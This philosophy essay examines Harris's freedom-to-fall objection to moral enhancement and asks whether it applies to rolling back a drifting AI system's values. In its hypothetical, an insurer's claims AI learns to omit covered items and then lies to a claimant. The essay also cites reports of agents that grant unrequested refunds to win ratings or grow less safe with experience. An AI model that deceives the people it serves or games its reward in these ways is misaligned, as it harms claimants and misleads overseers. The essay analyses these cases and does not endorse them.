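# The freedom-to-fall objection to preventing or reverting moral drift

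## Three ways to keep an agent good

The freedom-to-fall objection is an argument against making people, or other agents, unable to do wrong. Its name comes from a line in John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, and its best-known defender is the philosopher John Harris, who holds that an agent who is not free to do wrong cannot be virtuous. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) aimed the objection at moral bioenhancement, which means making people morally better by drugs, genetic change or other biological means. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had recommended such enhancement two years earlier, and they replied that better motives leave freedom intact. Both sides had in mind interventions made before a wrong act or at the moment of choice. It is less clear whether the objection also applies to restoring an agent's old values after its values have changed for the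 worse. This is already a practical question for AI systems, since engineers can replace a system that has gone astray with an earlier copy.

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to settle household claims. The system reads each claim, writes to the claimant and proposes a sum. After every case it stores notes on what worked, and it uses those notes in later cases. In the first weeks, its letters to a claimant with a burst pipe list both the ceiling and the carpet as covered. Some months later, the letters mention only the ceiling, because claimants who aren't told about the carpet accept sooner. Later still, the system gives a false answer to a claimant who asks about the carpet. The insurer's auditors eventually notice, and its engineers restore a copy of the system that they saved in the first week. The letters mention the carpet again. Then the system drifts again and the engineers restore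 it again, and this cycle repeats for as long as the insurer uses the system.

The insurer's agent has a human counterpart in an official who decides claims for a public compensation fund. She is honest with claimants for years, but under pressure to save money she begins to leave things out, and after a while she lies. Suppose doctors can return her to the values she held when she took the post, and do so whenever her honesty decays. Moral drift is the gradual change for the worse in the values she acts on. Restoration is her return to the earlier values, and rollback is the insurer's version, which puts back a saved copy. Restoration is guaranteed if an arrangement detects and reverses every drift, so that neither agent can stay bad for long. Are the honest letters they write between restorations the work of free agents, and does anyone deserve praise for them?

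The official's treatment is imaginary, since no known procedure restores a person's whole set of values. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a review of experiments on stimulating the brain from outside the skull, concludes that such methods are likely to shift only particular capacities, and not always in the desired direction. More empathy, for example, may make people kinder to their own group but also lead them to retaliate more harshly against outsiders. Something close to a procedure for restoring a whole set of values does exist for the AI system.

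### What a saved copy contains, and how a learning system drifts

A system like the insurer's is built around a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that training has adjusted. Engineers can save these numbers to a file and load them months later. The reloaded model will behave as it did when it was saved, provided that everything around it is also the same.

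That proviso matters because, according to *Agent Drift* (2026), groups of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that work together over long periods drift even though nobody retrains the model. The change builds up in the material the model reads before it answers, including shared memory, and each altered answer feeds back into that material. In the insurer's case the fault is in the stored notes, so the carpet would still be missing if the engineers restored the old weights but kept the notes. The saved copy therefore has to include the memory, which means a complete rollback also erases harmless things the system has learned since, such as what plumbers now charge.

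A system that only tries to do its job better might still learn to mislead. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a close parallel. A customer-service agent that could consult its past cases learned that refunds were linked to high ratings, and began offering refunds that customers had not requested. Nobody told it to do this; it inferred the rule from what had earned approval. The paper also reports tests of a coding agent on risky requests, once without memory and once with strategies distilled from its own experience. The agent became less safe as it accumulated experience. The insurer's claims system changes in the same way, but it is rewarded for closing files, so it learns to withhold information.

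Accounts differ on how fast drift happens. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats it as a slow deviation over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with nothing abnormal to detect at any single step. It cites simulations in which behaviour diverged markedly after about 1,000 interactions, and faster when experience was more varied. An insurer's agent handling 200 claims a day would reach 1,000 in one working week. The survey offers the figure only as an order of magnitude, because real work may vary much more or less than the simulations. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, however, finds that particular incidents can set off drift through memory, so the change need not be slow.

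Slow drift can also look like improvement to the people close to it. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) points out that a system may feel more useful and better attuned to its user as it drifts. The insurer's managers would see files closing faster and might well be pleased. Guaranteed restoration is therefore an idealisation, because it assumes an auditor who never mistakes such drift for improvement.

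These technical works measure departures from intended behaviour. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, defines goal drift as a shift away from the original instructions caused by biases accumulated in memory. Moral drift, by contrast, is a change in values, and whether an AI system has values in the sense that the official does is a separate question.

### Before, during and after the choice

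An insurer or a hospital that wants honest letters about carpets has three points at which it can step in.

An intervention can improve an agent's motives before the choice. The official takes a drug that strengthens her sympathy for claimants, or the engineers train the system further so that it gives accuracy more weight than speed. The official then reads the file, weighs the reasons and decides, and nothing will stop her if she decides to lie. Persson and Savulescu (2016) argue in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that enhancing sympathy means making someone feel more of it in response to reasons for feeling it. A drug that gave the official warm feelings but made her understand the claimant's situation less well would not count as enhancing her sympathy.

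An intervention can block a decision as it forms. A device in the official's brain detects that she is about to decide to lie and reverses the decision. The most discussed example is the God Machine, Savulescu and Persson's imagined computer that reads all minds and stops only decisions to do grave wrong. For the claims system, a second program could monitor the first one's reasoning and interrupt it before a misleading letter takes shape. Blocking leaves motives unchanged, so the official still wants to deceive. Persson and Savulescu therefore do not count it as moral enhancement, because it removes a person's ability to decide to do wrong without adding to her motivation to do right.

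An intervention can also revert an agent's values after they have changed. By the time the doctors arrive, the official has already decided to lie and done so, and several claimants have lost their carpets as a result. In that respect, reverting values leaves an agent more freedom to fall than blocking does, though at the claimants' expense. But it also changes the agent more, because it replaces the outlook behind all her decisions, while blocking removes only one decision.

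The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. An official whose values have been restored approaches her next letter with better motives than she had the week before, so reverting values is also a way of improving motives. It differs in that it responds to a change in her and aims to restore the values she used to have, whereas moral bioenhancement aims to make her better than she has ever been.

This makes restoration look more like medicine than enhancement. In *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of 85 articles, Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014) complain that the debate has paid little attention to the difference. They cite the view that returning a pathologically impaired person to normal moral functioning is medical treatment and should not be called enhancement, though they note that some participants in the debate reject the distinction. If a tumour caused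 the official's dishonesty, "treatment" is plainly the right word. If she simply came to care more about her superiors' approval than about claimants, it is much less obvious that she is ill. Specker and colleagues ask whether immoral conduct of pathological origin should be treated or punished. For ordinary corruption, most people would expect punishment.

### Agency, credit and the ability to do otherwise

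The dispute relies on four ideas from older debates about free will.

Moral agency is the capacity to recognise moral reasons, to act on them and to answer for what one does. An official who underpays a claimant is a moral agent because she could see that the claimant needed the money, could have acted on that, and owes an explanation. A faulty calculator that causes the same underpayment has none of these capacities, so we repair it without reproach. The idea is at least as old as Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, he held that praise and blame properly apply only to an agent with a capacity for decision, by which he meant a desire that results from deliberation.

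Credit is the praise an agent deserves for a good act, which is separate from how good the result is. Immanuel Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty brings in trade. His customers do as well as they would with a kinder man, but he earns no moral praise. So we can't tell whether the agent deserves credit for a full and accurate letter about the carpet until we know why the agent wrote it.

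According to the principle of alternate possibilities, a person is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) illustrates it with Kurt, who steals John's lunch. We blame Kurt until we learn that someone had brainwashed him into it, and the principle seems to explain why we then stop. Its critics answer that people in Kurt's position usually lack other things as well, such as a properly working capacity to reason, and that this may be what excuses them. In the restored official's case, it is hard to say which alternative matters, because she can lie in any given letter but cannot become a liar and remain one.

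Compatibilism is the view that freedom and responsibility can exist even if every choice is fully caused. It answers the threat to both from determinism, the view that the distant past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future. Thomas Hobbes, an early compatibilist, held that a person is free when nothing stops them from doing what they want to do. On this view, the official who tells the truth because she cares about claimants acts freely, even if her upbringing made it inevitable that she would care. Hobbes's successors added that she "could have lied" in the sense that she would have lied if she had wanted to.

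The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives a counterexample to this analysis. Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her unable to want to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy or a black one, and she happily takes the black. She would have taken the blond puppy if she had wanted it, but she could not want it, so she was not really able to choose it. Many later compatibilists have therefore given up the claim that freedom requires the ability to do otherwise. An official whose treatment left her unable to want to deceive would be in much the same position, and much of the disagreement between Harris and his opponents is over whether this affects how much credit she deserves for being honest.

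### The argument of 2008

Persson and Savulescu began with a concern about weapons rather than freedom. Their 2008 article, which opened the debate together with one by Tom Douglas in the same special issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, starts from the premise that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they defend this premise with an everyday case. Most of their readers have access to a car and could drive it into a crowd on any day, but very few will ever have the chance to save as many lives, since that requires a threat to those lives and a rescuer in the right place. They also argue more generally that a human life depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them is enough to end it, while a rescuer secures only one and must leave the rest to others.

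Persson and Savulescu then argue that scientific progress puts nuclear and biological weapons within reach of small groups and eventually of single individuals. Among billions of people, a few will want to use them. Drugs or implants that make people cleverer would speed up science and so bring the danger closer. No current or foreseeable moral enhancement could ensure that nobody uses these weapons. They conclude that scientific progress is in one respect for the worse until effective moral enhancement is available. The worst outcome, which they call Ultimate Harm, is an act that makes worthwhile life on the planet impossible for ever, and no one can confer a benefit that is permanent in the same way.

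Harris found the first premise absurd. In December 2009 Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on a flight to Detroit with 290 people on board, overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved them all within minutes. Persson and Savulescu answered that they had never denied that such rescues happen, only that the opportunity is common. Their reply seems stronger, since Schuringa could save the passengers only because someone else had found it easy to endanger them. Their step from a dangerous few to everyone's biology is more open to doubt. Specker and colleagues report the objection that these evils stem from defective institutions as well as defective characters. Persson and Savulescu themselves conceded in 2008 that biomedical treatment of moral dispositions was possible "only to a very small extent".

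Persson and Savulescu think that if safe and effective means of moral enhancement are ever developed, their use should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need them are the least likely to volunteer. Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, doubts that everyone would have to take part. Immoral behaviour spreads from person to person somewhat as infections do, so if enough people were enhanced, it might spread more slowly even among the rest, as with herd immunity. This could well make a society more decent, but it is a weaker answer to the 2008 argument, in which even one unenhanced person with the right weapon is too great a danger.

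The same difficulty affects the improvement of motives in general. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) distinguishes an enhancement that will ensure moral improvement from one that will merely make people more motivated to be moral, and notes that the 2008 article did not highlight the difference. Stronger sympathy would presumably reduce the number of would-be mass murderers, but preventing every mass murder would take something closer to the God Machine. Guaranteed restoration is also meant to ensure a result, that no drift will last, and it applies to agents whose worst act may be writing a false letter about a carpet.

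## What Harris means by the freedom to fall

Harris builds his objection on a line from the third book of Milton's *Paradise Lost*. God foresees Adam's disobedience but refuses the blame, saying he made Adam "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Adam knew the rule and was strong enough to keep it, and nothing forced him to break it. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris takes the line as a description of any moral agent. Knowing the good makes us sufficient to stand, but whether we act on that knowledge is up to us, and freedom lies in "the space between knowing the good and doing the good". For Harris, the compensation official is free because knowing that she ought to tell a claimant about the carpet does not settle what she will write.

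In *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, Diéguez and Véliz quote the key passage of Harris's argument. Harris writes that autonomy requires both the possibility of falling and the freedom to choose to fall. Without it, "good cannot be a choice", and virtue disappears along with freedom, because there is "no virtue in doing what you must". Harris does not number his premises, but the argument is roughly as follows.

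1. An agent is autonomous only if it can do wrong and is free to choose to do wrong.
2. If an agent lacks this freedom, it does good because it must and not because it chooses to.
3. There is no virtue in doing what one must.
4. So an agent without the freedom to fall is neither autonomous nor virtuous, however well it behaves.
5. Some forms of moral bioenhancement would make it impossible for people to do wrong, or to choose to.
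6. So those forms would deprive people of autonomy and virtue.
7. This loss is worse than the harm that such enhancement would prevent.
8. So nobody should pursue those forms of enhancement.

Steps 1 to 4 describe freedom and virtue in general and would apply to any moral agent. Step 5 depends on what a particular treatment does. A drug that makes the official somewhat more sympathetic leaves her able to lie, so the argument as it stands does not apply to her. Harris later softened step 5, saying that moral enhancement would remove "some significant measure of our freedom" rather than all of it. Step 7 is a value judgement, and without it step 6 would only describe a loss that might be worth accepting.

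The word "must" in steps 2 and 3 is also ambiguous. If a device reverses the official's decisions, she must tell the truth. But an official who could never bring herself to deceive a pensioner with a flooded kitchen might also say that she must tell the truth, and most people would think better of her for it.

### How much "can" the argument needs

Step 1 requires that the agent can do wrong, but it is not obvious how strong this "can" has to be. In *How to be good* (2016), which incorporates the 2010 article, Harris writes that some version of compatibilism is probably right. If so, "the official can lie" must mean something modest, such as that she will lie if she decides to.

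Elsewhere in the book Harris seems to want more than this. Persson and Savulescu point out that he defends the principle of alternate possibilities by linking it to the maxim that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. He argues that the maxim is incompatible with determinism and that indeterminism implies the principle, so anyone who denies the principle must also deny the maxim. Persson and Savulescu restate this as a valid argument, but a compatibilist would reject its first step, that the maxim implies indeterminism. Harris concedes in a footnote that his argument leaves no room for a compatibilist reading of the maxim. Persson and Savulescu suggest that a compatibilist who wants to keep the principle should read "can" in the modest way throughout.

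That would make Harris consistent, but the modest reading is too weak for his purposes, for the same reason it failed in the case of Danielle and the blond puppy. On that reading, an official whose treatment left her unable to decide to lie would still count as able to lie, yet Harris clearly does not regard her as free to fall. This is presumably why he asks for the freedom to choose to fall as well as the possibility of falling. He still needs to explain when a compatibilist should say that an agent is able to choose.

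### What Harris does not oppose

In *Taking liberties with free fall*, Harris (2014) says that he has advocated human enhancement for over 30 years and sees nothing inherently wrong with moral bioenhancement. He had already written in 2013 that he was sure some forms would leave room for freedom, but he doubted whether the forms then under discussion were among them.

He is even more favourable to education and reasoning. *The composite redesign of humanity's nature*, a review of his book, quotes his view that science, innovation and the production of knowledge, "particularly education", are our only proven forms of moral enhancement. Savarino reads the book as a defence of cognitive enhancement, which improves people's thinking and understanding and can sometimes improve them morally too. If a drug helped the official follow the small print of a policy, or foresee what a missing payment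 would mean for a family with a ruined floor, Harris would presumably not object.

Harris objects to treatments that change attitudes directly. In passages from 2014 that Diéguez and Véliz quote, he says that such an intervention "is designed to bypass reasoning". He then defines the freedom to fall more narrowly than before, as the freedom to decide *for reasons* whether to fall, where the reasons concern what is best all things considered. He adds that people should remain free to keep testing their values by seeing whether holding them does any good. In *Moral Blindness*, he says that being good takes more than happening to do no evil, because a good person uses evidence and argument to choose not to do wrong. This standard would exclude the official who leaves nothing out of her letters because she has never thought of doing otherwise.

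Without the appeal to reasoning, Harris would have trouble explaining why he welcomes schools but distrusts drugs. Huang objects in *Moral Enhancement, Self-Governance, and Resistance* that if an intervention damages moral agency by making people less likely to fall, then moral education damages it too, because it is meant to have the same effect. Harris can reply that a teacher offers reasons the pupil can examine and reject. That reply is fair, but it changes the objection from one about the options a drug removes to one about how the drug works.

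Diéguez and Véliz notice this change. They take Harris's original complaint to be mainly about missing alternatives, and his later one to be about self-determination, meaning that the agent, not some outside will, governs her actions. An agent can lose either without the other. Good arguments might convince the official so thoroughly that lying is no longer an option for her, although nothing has bypassed her reasoning. A mild drug might change her feelings without her thinking about it, yet leave her capable of lying.

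Some people know what they ought to do and fail to do it, and better reasoning alone may not help them. Harris says little about what would. According to Persson and Savulescu, he holds that someone who feels too little sympathy for the global poor needs only to know what is right and that they ought to do it, and he calls enhancing sympathy "ethically otiose". For weakness of will he prescribes "stiffening the sinews", a phrase from Shakespeare. Persson and Savulescu reply that this can only be a metaphor for strengthening motivation, which is what they wanted to do. They seem to be right about the metaphor, but Harris could still insist that the effort should be the agent's own, since he locates freedom in the gap between knowing and doing.

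### Choosing to fall and falling

Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, finds two ambiguities in Harris's position. One concerns what the agent has to be free to do. At times Harris is worried about freedom of action, the freedom to perform a particular act. He objects to measures that would make it impossible to *do* immoral things and criticises Tom Douglas for contemplating "making the unacceptable undoable". At other times he is worried about freedom of choice, the freedom to decide what sort of acts to perform, as when he celebrates "the exhilaration and joy of choosing".

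His critics have interpreted him in different ways. Persson and Savulescu took him to mean that moral enhancement would make it impossible to act immorally. The philosopher David DeGrazia, who defends moral bioenhancement, took him to mean that it would remove the freedom to choose to do wrong. Diéguez and Véliz also think he means freedom of choice, because it is hard to see how a change in someone's motives could be an external obstacle to action.

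Pugh uses Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* to show that the two freedoms differ. Alex, a very violent young man, undergoes the Ludovico technique, an extreme form of aversion therapy. Afterwards, whenever he begins to form an intention to hurt someone, he becomes nauseous and cannot carry it out. The prison chaplain thinks Alex has lost the ability to choose. Pugh agrees with the bioethicist John McMillan that the chaplain is factually mistaken, because Alex can still choose violence and has lost only the ability to commit it.

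Pugh then imagines a revised Ludovico technique, which changes Alex's emotions or motives so that he never decides on violence. This version does take away his freedom of choice. After the original treatment, the official would decide to leave out the carpet, feel sick and put it back in, whereas after the revised treatment she would never decide to leave it out. The claimant would receive the same letter in both cases. But the original technique, like other ways of blocking, leaves bad motives unchanged, so it does not meet Douglas's definition of moral enhancement, which requires a reasonable expectation of better motives.

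The original case is perhaps less clear-cut than Pugh needs, since the nausea begins while Alex is still forming his intention. Pugh also allows, in a footnote, that the chaplain may be indirectly right. People who believe they have very few options may adapt their preferences to those options, so a man who knows that violence will make him ill may in time stop choosing it.

The two freedoms are hard to separate, and Pugh thinks Harris takes this for granted rather than being merely confused. Someone who cannot form the desire to do something cannot use the freedom to do it, so the revised technique makes violence impossible to carry out as well as to choose. What we think we can do also affects what we choose. Aristotle made a similar point when he described rational choice as a deliberative desire for things in our power.

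But if Harris values the two freedoms only in combination, he loses a defence that is open to Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar who writes on mental freedom. Bublitz can say that it is right to restrain a would-be murderer but still deeply problematic to interfere with the murderer's choices. Pugh argues that Harris cannot say this. Unless Harris can explain why it is worse to restrict action by interfering with choice than by other means, he has to regard a prison cell and a drug as equally objectionable when they rule out the same acts.

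### Liberty, responsibility, virtue or praise

Pugh also finds an ambiguity in why Harris thinks the freedom to fall matters. In 2010 Harris said that autonomy and virtue both depend on it. Persson and Savulescu took him to mean that people who could not have fallen deserve no praise for standing, and they answered that the God Machine takes no credit away from people it never has to stop. Harris rejected this reading in another 2014 article, which Pugh quotes: "The issue is not praiseworthiness; it is liberty." He added that he was not talking about the state of the agent's soul. But in the same article he said that he was talking "precisely about moral responsibility", and that the God Machine would threaten the responsibility even of people who never chose to do wrong.

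These claims are hard to reconcile. We usually ask whether the official is responsible for an honest letter because we want to know whether she deserves credit for it. And virtue, which Harris said was at stake, looks very much like a state of the soul. Milton does not help him here either, since a few lines after the words Harris borrows, God asks what praise his creatures could have received for obedience that was not free.

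The claim about liberty is easier to defend on its own. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris asks the reader to imagine that someone has cancelled your passport without telling you. You are proud of the passport and reassured by having it, even when you have no plans to travel. You never go near a border, so you never find out that officials would turn you back. Harris thinks it would be odd to say that you had suffered no harm. He also imagines that the God Machine erases his knowledge of Italian while he sleeps, and that he dies before he would next have spoken it. He is surely right that losing an ability can leave a person worse off even if they never try to use it.

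These examples don't support the claim about virtue, though. Suppose a woman turns down a job abroad to nurse her father, and never learns that her passport had already been cancelled. She was not free to leave the country, yet she seems to deserve as much praise for staying as a neighbour who did the same with a valid passport. If so, an arrangement can wrong people by taking away a liberty without reducing the credit they deserve, and an argument from liberty alone does not support step 3.

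### Pugh's Aristotelian reading

Pugh thinks a broadly Aristotelian view of virtue and happiness makes Harris's remarks consistent. He does not claim that Harris holds exactly this view, but he finds many of its central claims in Harris's texts.

Harris writes that "to be an agent is to be capable of action", and that decisions which cannot lead to action are morally barren. Pugh infers that, for Harris, responsibility requires a free choice that can also make a robust difference to what happens in the world. Pugh calls this the "counterfactual external-state responsibility thesis". It is counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, and it concerns external states because the difference must occur outside the agent's mind.

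People living under the God Machine fail this test whenever they are deciding whether to commit a grave wrong. A man who decides not to kill his rival makes no difference to whether the rival lives, because the machine would have prevented the killing. Harris can therefore say that the machine undermines this man's responsibility even though it never intervened in his decision.

Pugh next draws on Aristotle's distinction between having a virtue and exercising it. Virtue of character is a settled disposition that people acquire by habituation. Aristotle defines the highest human good, eudaimonia (usually translated as happiness or flourishing), as *activity* of the soul in accordance with virtue, so having the disposition is not enough. A generous woman who is asleep still has her generosity but is not exercising it. If exercising a virtue requires choices that make a difference, then people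 whose choices make no difference cannot flourish, and this is a loss even for those who would never want to do wrong.

The last step concerns praise, which Aristotle says we give to things for how they stand in relation to something else. Virtue deserves praise because it makes people likely to act nobly. Eudaimonia is the best of things, so we honour it instead of praising it, since there is nothing higher for it to stand in relation to. Harris can therefore say without contradiction that virtue depends on the freedom to fall and that praise is not the issue, because he fears losing the flourishing life itself. This also gives Pugh a reply to the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, who thinks that only a religious believer will be convinced that virtue matters in itself. A virtue ethicist who doesn't believe in God can answer that people gain eudaimonia by being good.

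This reading makes Harris consistent, but it leaves him with little to say about credit. If we praise the disposition, then a generous person under the God Machine would still seem praiseworthy, even though the machine prevents her from living the best kind of life.

### Does responsibility require making a difference?

Much of this reading rests on the thesis that people are responsible only if their choices affect what happens, and Pugh gives two ways of resisting that thesis. The official in the earlier example has a device in her brain that would reverse any decision to lie. She decides to be honest, so the device does nothing. The claimant would have heard about the carpet whatever the official decided, so by Harris's test the official is not responsible.

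Someone who agrees with Harris that responsibility requires alternatives can still reject this result. Although the official could not control whether the truth came out, she controlled whether she told it herself or the device made her tell it, and that may be the only alternative she needs to be responsible. Pugh calls this counterfactual *internal-state* responsibility.

The more radical response is that she needs no alternatives at all. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish regulative control, which requires alternatives that are really open to the agent, from guidance control. An agent has guidance control if the action comes from the agent's own way of making decisions and that way is moderately responsive to reasons. The official has guidance control if her own deliberation produced the honest letter and would have produced a different one given good reason,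 for example if the policy had excluded carpets.

An ordinary office example casts further doubt on the thesis. Suppose a conscientious supervisor reads every letter before it goes out and adds anything missing. The claimant will now hear about the carpet whatever the official writes. The official may not be responsible for the claimant's being told, since that would have happened anyway. But it would be strange to conclude that she is not responsible for writing honestly, or that she cannot exercise honesty while she has a careful colleague. Harris might answer that without her honesty, the draft would have been dishonest. But that makes very little difference to the world, and if it is enough, his condition is much less demanding than it sounded.

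Pugh raises two more problems with the appeal to flourishing, and both weaken step 7. Flourishing may require friends, money and good health, which other people's wrongdoing can take away, so preventing serious wrongs might protect more flourishing than it destroys. And utilitarians who measure a good life by pleasure or satisfied desires have no reason to accept Aristotle's account of it.

### Five versions of the objection

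Harris's writings therefore contain several objections, and an intervention may be open to one of them and not to others.

- *Choice.* An agent who cannot decide to do wrong is not free. This tells against the revised Ludovico technique and against any device that reverses decisions.
- *Action.* An agent is not responsible unless its choices make a difference to what happens. Blocking fails this test most clearly. Restoration appears to pass it, because the official's lies reach claimants before the doctors reach her.
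- *Reasoning.* An agent is not free if someone has changed its values in a way that bypasses its reasoning, even if all its options remain. This may be the most serious version for restoration, since an engineer who loads a saved copy does not try to persuade the system of anything.
- *Credit.* There is no virtue in doing what one must, so an agent who cannot fall deserves no praise for behaving well. Harris implied this in 2010 and said in 2014 that it was not the issue.
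- *Liberty.* Losing the freedom to do wrong is bad in itself, even for an agent who would never have used it and who deserves full credit for everything it does.

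## Improving motives before the choice

Suppose the compensation official is deciding a claim about a burst pipe, and her superior wants the month's payments kept low. She cares a little about the claimant but rather more about her superior's approval, so she is inclined to leave the carpet out of the payment. A drug might strengthen her sympathy for the claimant or weaken her craving for approval, and in either case the decision would still be hers.

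Persson and Savulescu mostly have the first kind of change in mind. They take the central moral dispositions to be a sense of justice and altruism. By altruism they mean both vividly imagining what another person's life is like and caring how it goes. Douglas (2011) proposes the second kind in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*. Because people disagree about which motives are good, he suggests weakening "counter-moral emotions", which interfere with moral reasoning, sympathy and any other plausible candidate for a good motive. Harris's complaint about bypassing reasoning applies to both changes if a drug acts directly on her feelings.

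### A reply for either theory of free will

Persson and Savulescu answer Harris with a dilemma. If freedom is compatible with determinism, the official can be free even when prior causes settle whether she does what she thinks is good. A "judicious use" of moral bioenhancement then does not reduce her freedom, because it only means that those causes lead her to do what she thinks is good more often, or perhaps always. If she is instead free only because nothing fully settles whether she does what she thinks is good, no drug can settle it either, and her freedom limits how effective the drug can be. They conclude that moral bioenhancement leaves freedom intact whichever theory is true.

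The first half of the dilemma assumes compatibilism, but Harris can hardly object to that, since he thinks some version of it is probably right. Compatibilists do, however, think that some causes make a choice unfree, and most would excuse Kurt, the brainwashed thief, because of what was done to him. In a passage that Diéguez and Véliz quote, Bublitz draws on Fischer and Ravizza to argue that responsibility depends partly on how people acquired their preferences. On this view, two people could be psychologically identical at a given moment and yet differ in responsibility, because one acquired her preferences in a way that bypassed her capacity for reason.

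So the first half shows only that a drug doesn't remove freedom merely by making good conduct certain. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks certainty is the problem, but it begs the question against Harris's later writings, where he objects to how the drug produces that certainty. The word "judicious" doesn't specify which ways of producing it are acceptable.

The second half has a different weakness. Persson and Savulescu assume that if we are undetermined, we are undetermined by nature and will remain so after treatment. But if the official's freedom depends on some indeterminacy in how her brain reaches decisions, a treatment might remove it. Such a treatment would be fully effective and would also end her freedom, as Harris fears.

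Defenders of strengthening sympathy could reply that it makes wrongdoing less likely without making it impossible. Suppose an official used to lie in one letter in ten and now, with stronger sympathy, lies in one in a thousand. She can still lie, so she is still free in the sense that requires an open alternative. Harris might say that she has lost a "significant measure" of her freedom because lying has become so unlikely. But then he would also have to say that a claimant who tempts her with a bribe makes her freer, since the bribe makes lying more likely.

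This half of the dilemma is awkward for Persson and Savulescu themselves, however, because they want to prevent a catastrophe that a single person could cause. Suppose that a million people could each destroy life on Earth and that, after enhancement, each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

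### What an honest person cannot do

In 2010 Harris contrasted measures that make immoral acts impossible with measures that give us reasons not to commit them. Persson and Savulescu think he is picturing mindless robots. In their view, enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today, and both groups would find wrongdoing "psychologically or motivationally" impossible. An enhanced official, for example, would know how to write a misleading letter and nobody would stop her from sending it, but she could not bring herself to do it.

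Harris's remark that there is no virtue in doing what one must is ambiguous, because "must" can describe either a compulsion or a response to reasons. Suppose a drug has left an official unable to bring herself to cheat a pensioner. If she can't do it because of what she sees in the pensioner's situation, she is not under a compulsion. One way to check is to change the situation. Suppose a violent man phones and asks for the new address of the wife who has left him. A good official would readily lie and say there is no address on file. If the enhanced official could do the same, she is still responding to reasons. If the drug had left her unable to lie to anyone, she couldn't do so even to protect the wife, and her honesty would look more like a compulsion than a virtue.

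Persson and Savulescu would not call the second drug a moral enhancement. In *Enharrisment*, a further reply to Harris, they distinguish moral enhancement from interventions that promote moral behaviour but undermine freedom, and they claim only that moral enhancement does not *necessarily* undermine freedom. Their position is therefore easier to defend than it looks, but partly because of how they define their terms. Only testing could show whether a particular drug would produce a reasonable person or a compulsive truth-teller.

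Persson and Savulescu claim only that enhanced people will be unable to do what they themselves *regard* as immoral. People with false moral beliefs can still do terrible things with a clear conscience. Douglas gives the example of Heinrich Himmler, who believed that morality required exterminating the Jews and therefore suppressing any sympathy for them. Likewise, an official who sincerely thinks that most claimants are cheats could go on underpaying them, however strongly she wanted to do right. Only better judgement, not better motives, would prevent such wrongs. This gives some support to Harris's emphasis on reasoning, though Persson and Savulescu also think that moral action needs sound judgement, since sympathy tends to focus on nearby suffering and neglect distant suffering.

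Persson and Savulescu also compare women with men. Relying on the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, they argue that women in general have a greater capacity for empathy than men, and they link this to men's greater share of violent crime. Biomedical treatment could make men more like women, or rather "more like the men who are more like women", in empathy and aggression. Since women are not less free than men, Persson and Savulescu see no reason why the treated men would be less free. The argument does not really depend on whether Baron-Cohen is right about the sexes, because the same comparison could be made between any two people who differ in sympathy.

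Harris agrees with Persson and Savulescu that a strong disposition to be kind does not in itself make anyone unfree. They point out that in *How to be good* he proposes a "radical feminization of men" and says we have no reason to think that women are less free. Harris replied that he had raised the idea before them, in half a chapter on an all-female society in *The Value of Life* (1985).

Pugh observes that some critics object to one person's taking control of another's desires. They can accept that women are no less free for being more altruistic and still hold that a man loses freedom when someone else uses the drug to make him more altruistic. Their objection is to who gave him his motives, which the comparison with women doesn't address.

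### Taking a bias away

Douglas goes further and argues that better motives can increase freedom rather than merely leave it intact. He imagines James, a district court judge who grew up in a racist environment and knows that emotional responses from his childhood still affect his work. When a defendant is African-American, James is more inclined to steer the jury towards a guilty verdict or recommend a harsher sentence. A drug would reduce this bias. According to Douglas, such an intervention removes a "brute constraint" on a person's freedom to be moral, and it is hard to see how it takes away any freedom to be immoral. After taking the drug, James could still sentence a defendant unfairly, but he would be less influenced by a bias he never chose.

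Harris doubts that a drug is the right way to treat prejudice. He thinks prejudice, unlike a fear of spiders, usually depends on false beliefs, for which education is the obvious remedy. Douglas replies that psychologists have found implicit racial bias, a kind of automatic fear or disgust, even in people who hold few negative stereotypes. A treatment also doesn't have to address the cause of what it treats. If someone fears spiders because she wrongly believes that they are poisonous, a therapist can reduce the fear by exposing her to increasingly spider-like things, without correcting the belief.

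Diéguez and Véliz also cite an experiment with 60 Dutch students, reported by Sellaro and colleagues in 2015. The researchers passed a weak electric current through the skull to the medial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in forming impressions of other people. The stimulation reduced the students' implicit bias in response to Moroccan names. It bypassed their reasoning in the sense that nobody had offered them an argument or made them ashamed of their prejudice. Diéguez and Véliz nevertheless think it gave the students more control over reactions they did not want. This is one laboratory study of an effect whose mechanism remains unclear, and it is too little to infer that stimulation would lead James to pass fairer sentences. But it makes it harder to assume that whatever bypasses reasoning must also weaken it.

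Douglas concedes that giving someone a powerful desire to donate to charity might take away some of their freedom, because the new desire could act as a brute force on their true self. This concession seems to me more important than he suggests. Weakening the official's craving for approval looks like James's case, but giving her a sympathy she has never felt looks more like implanting the desire to donate, and stronger sympathy is what Persson and Savulescu mainly want.

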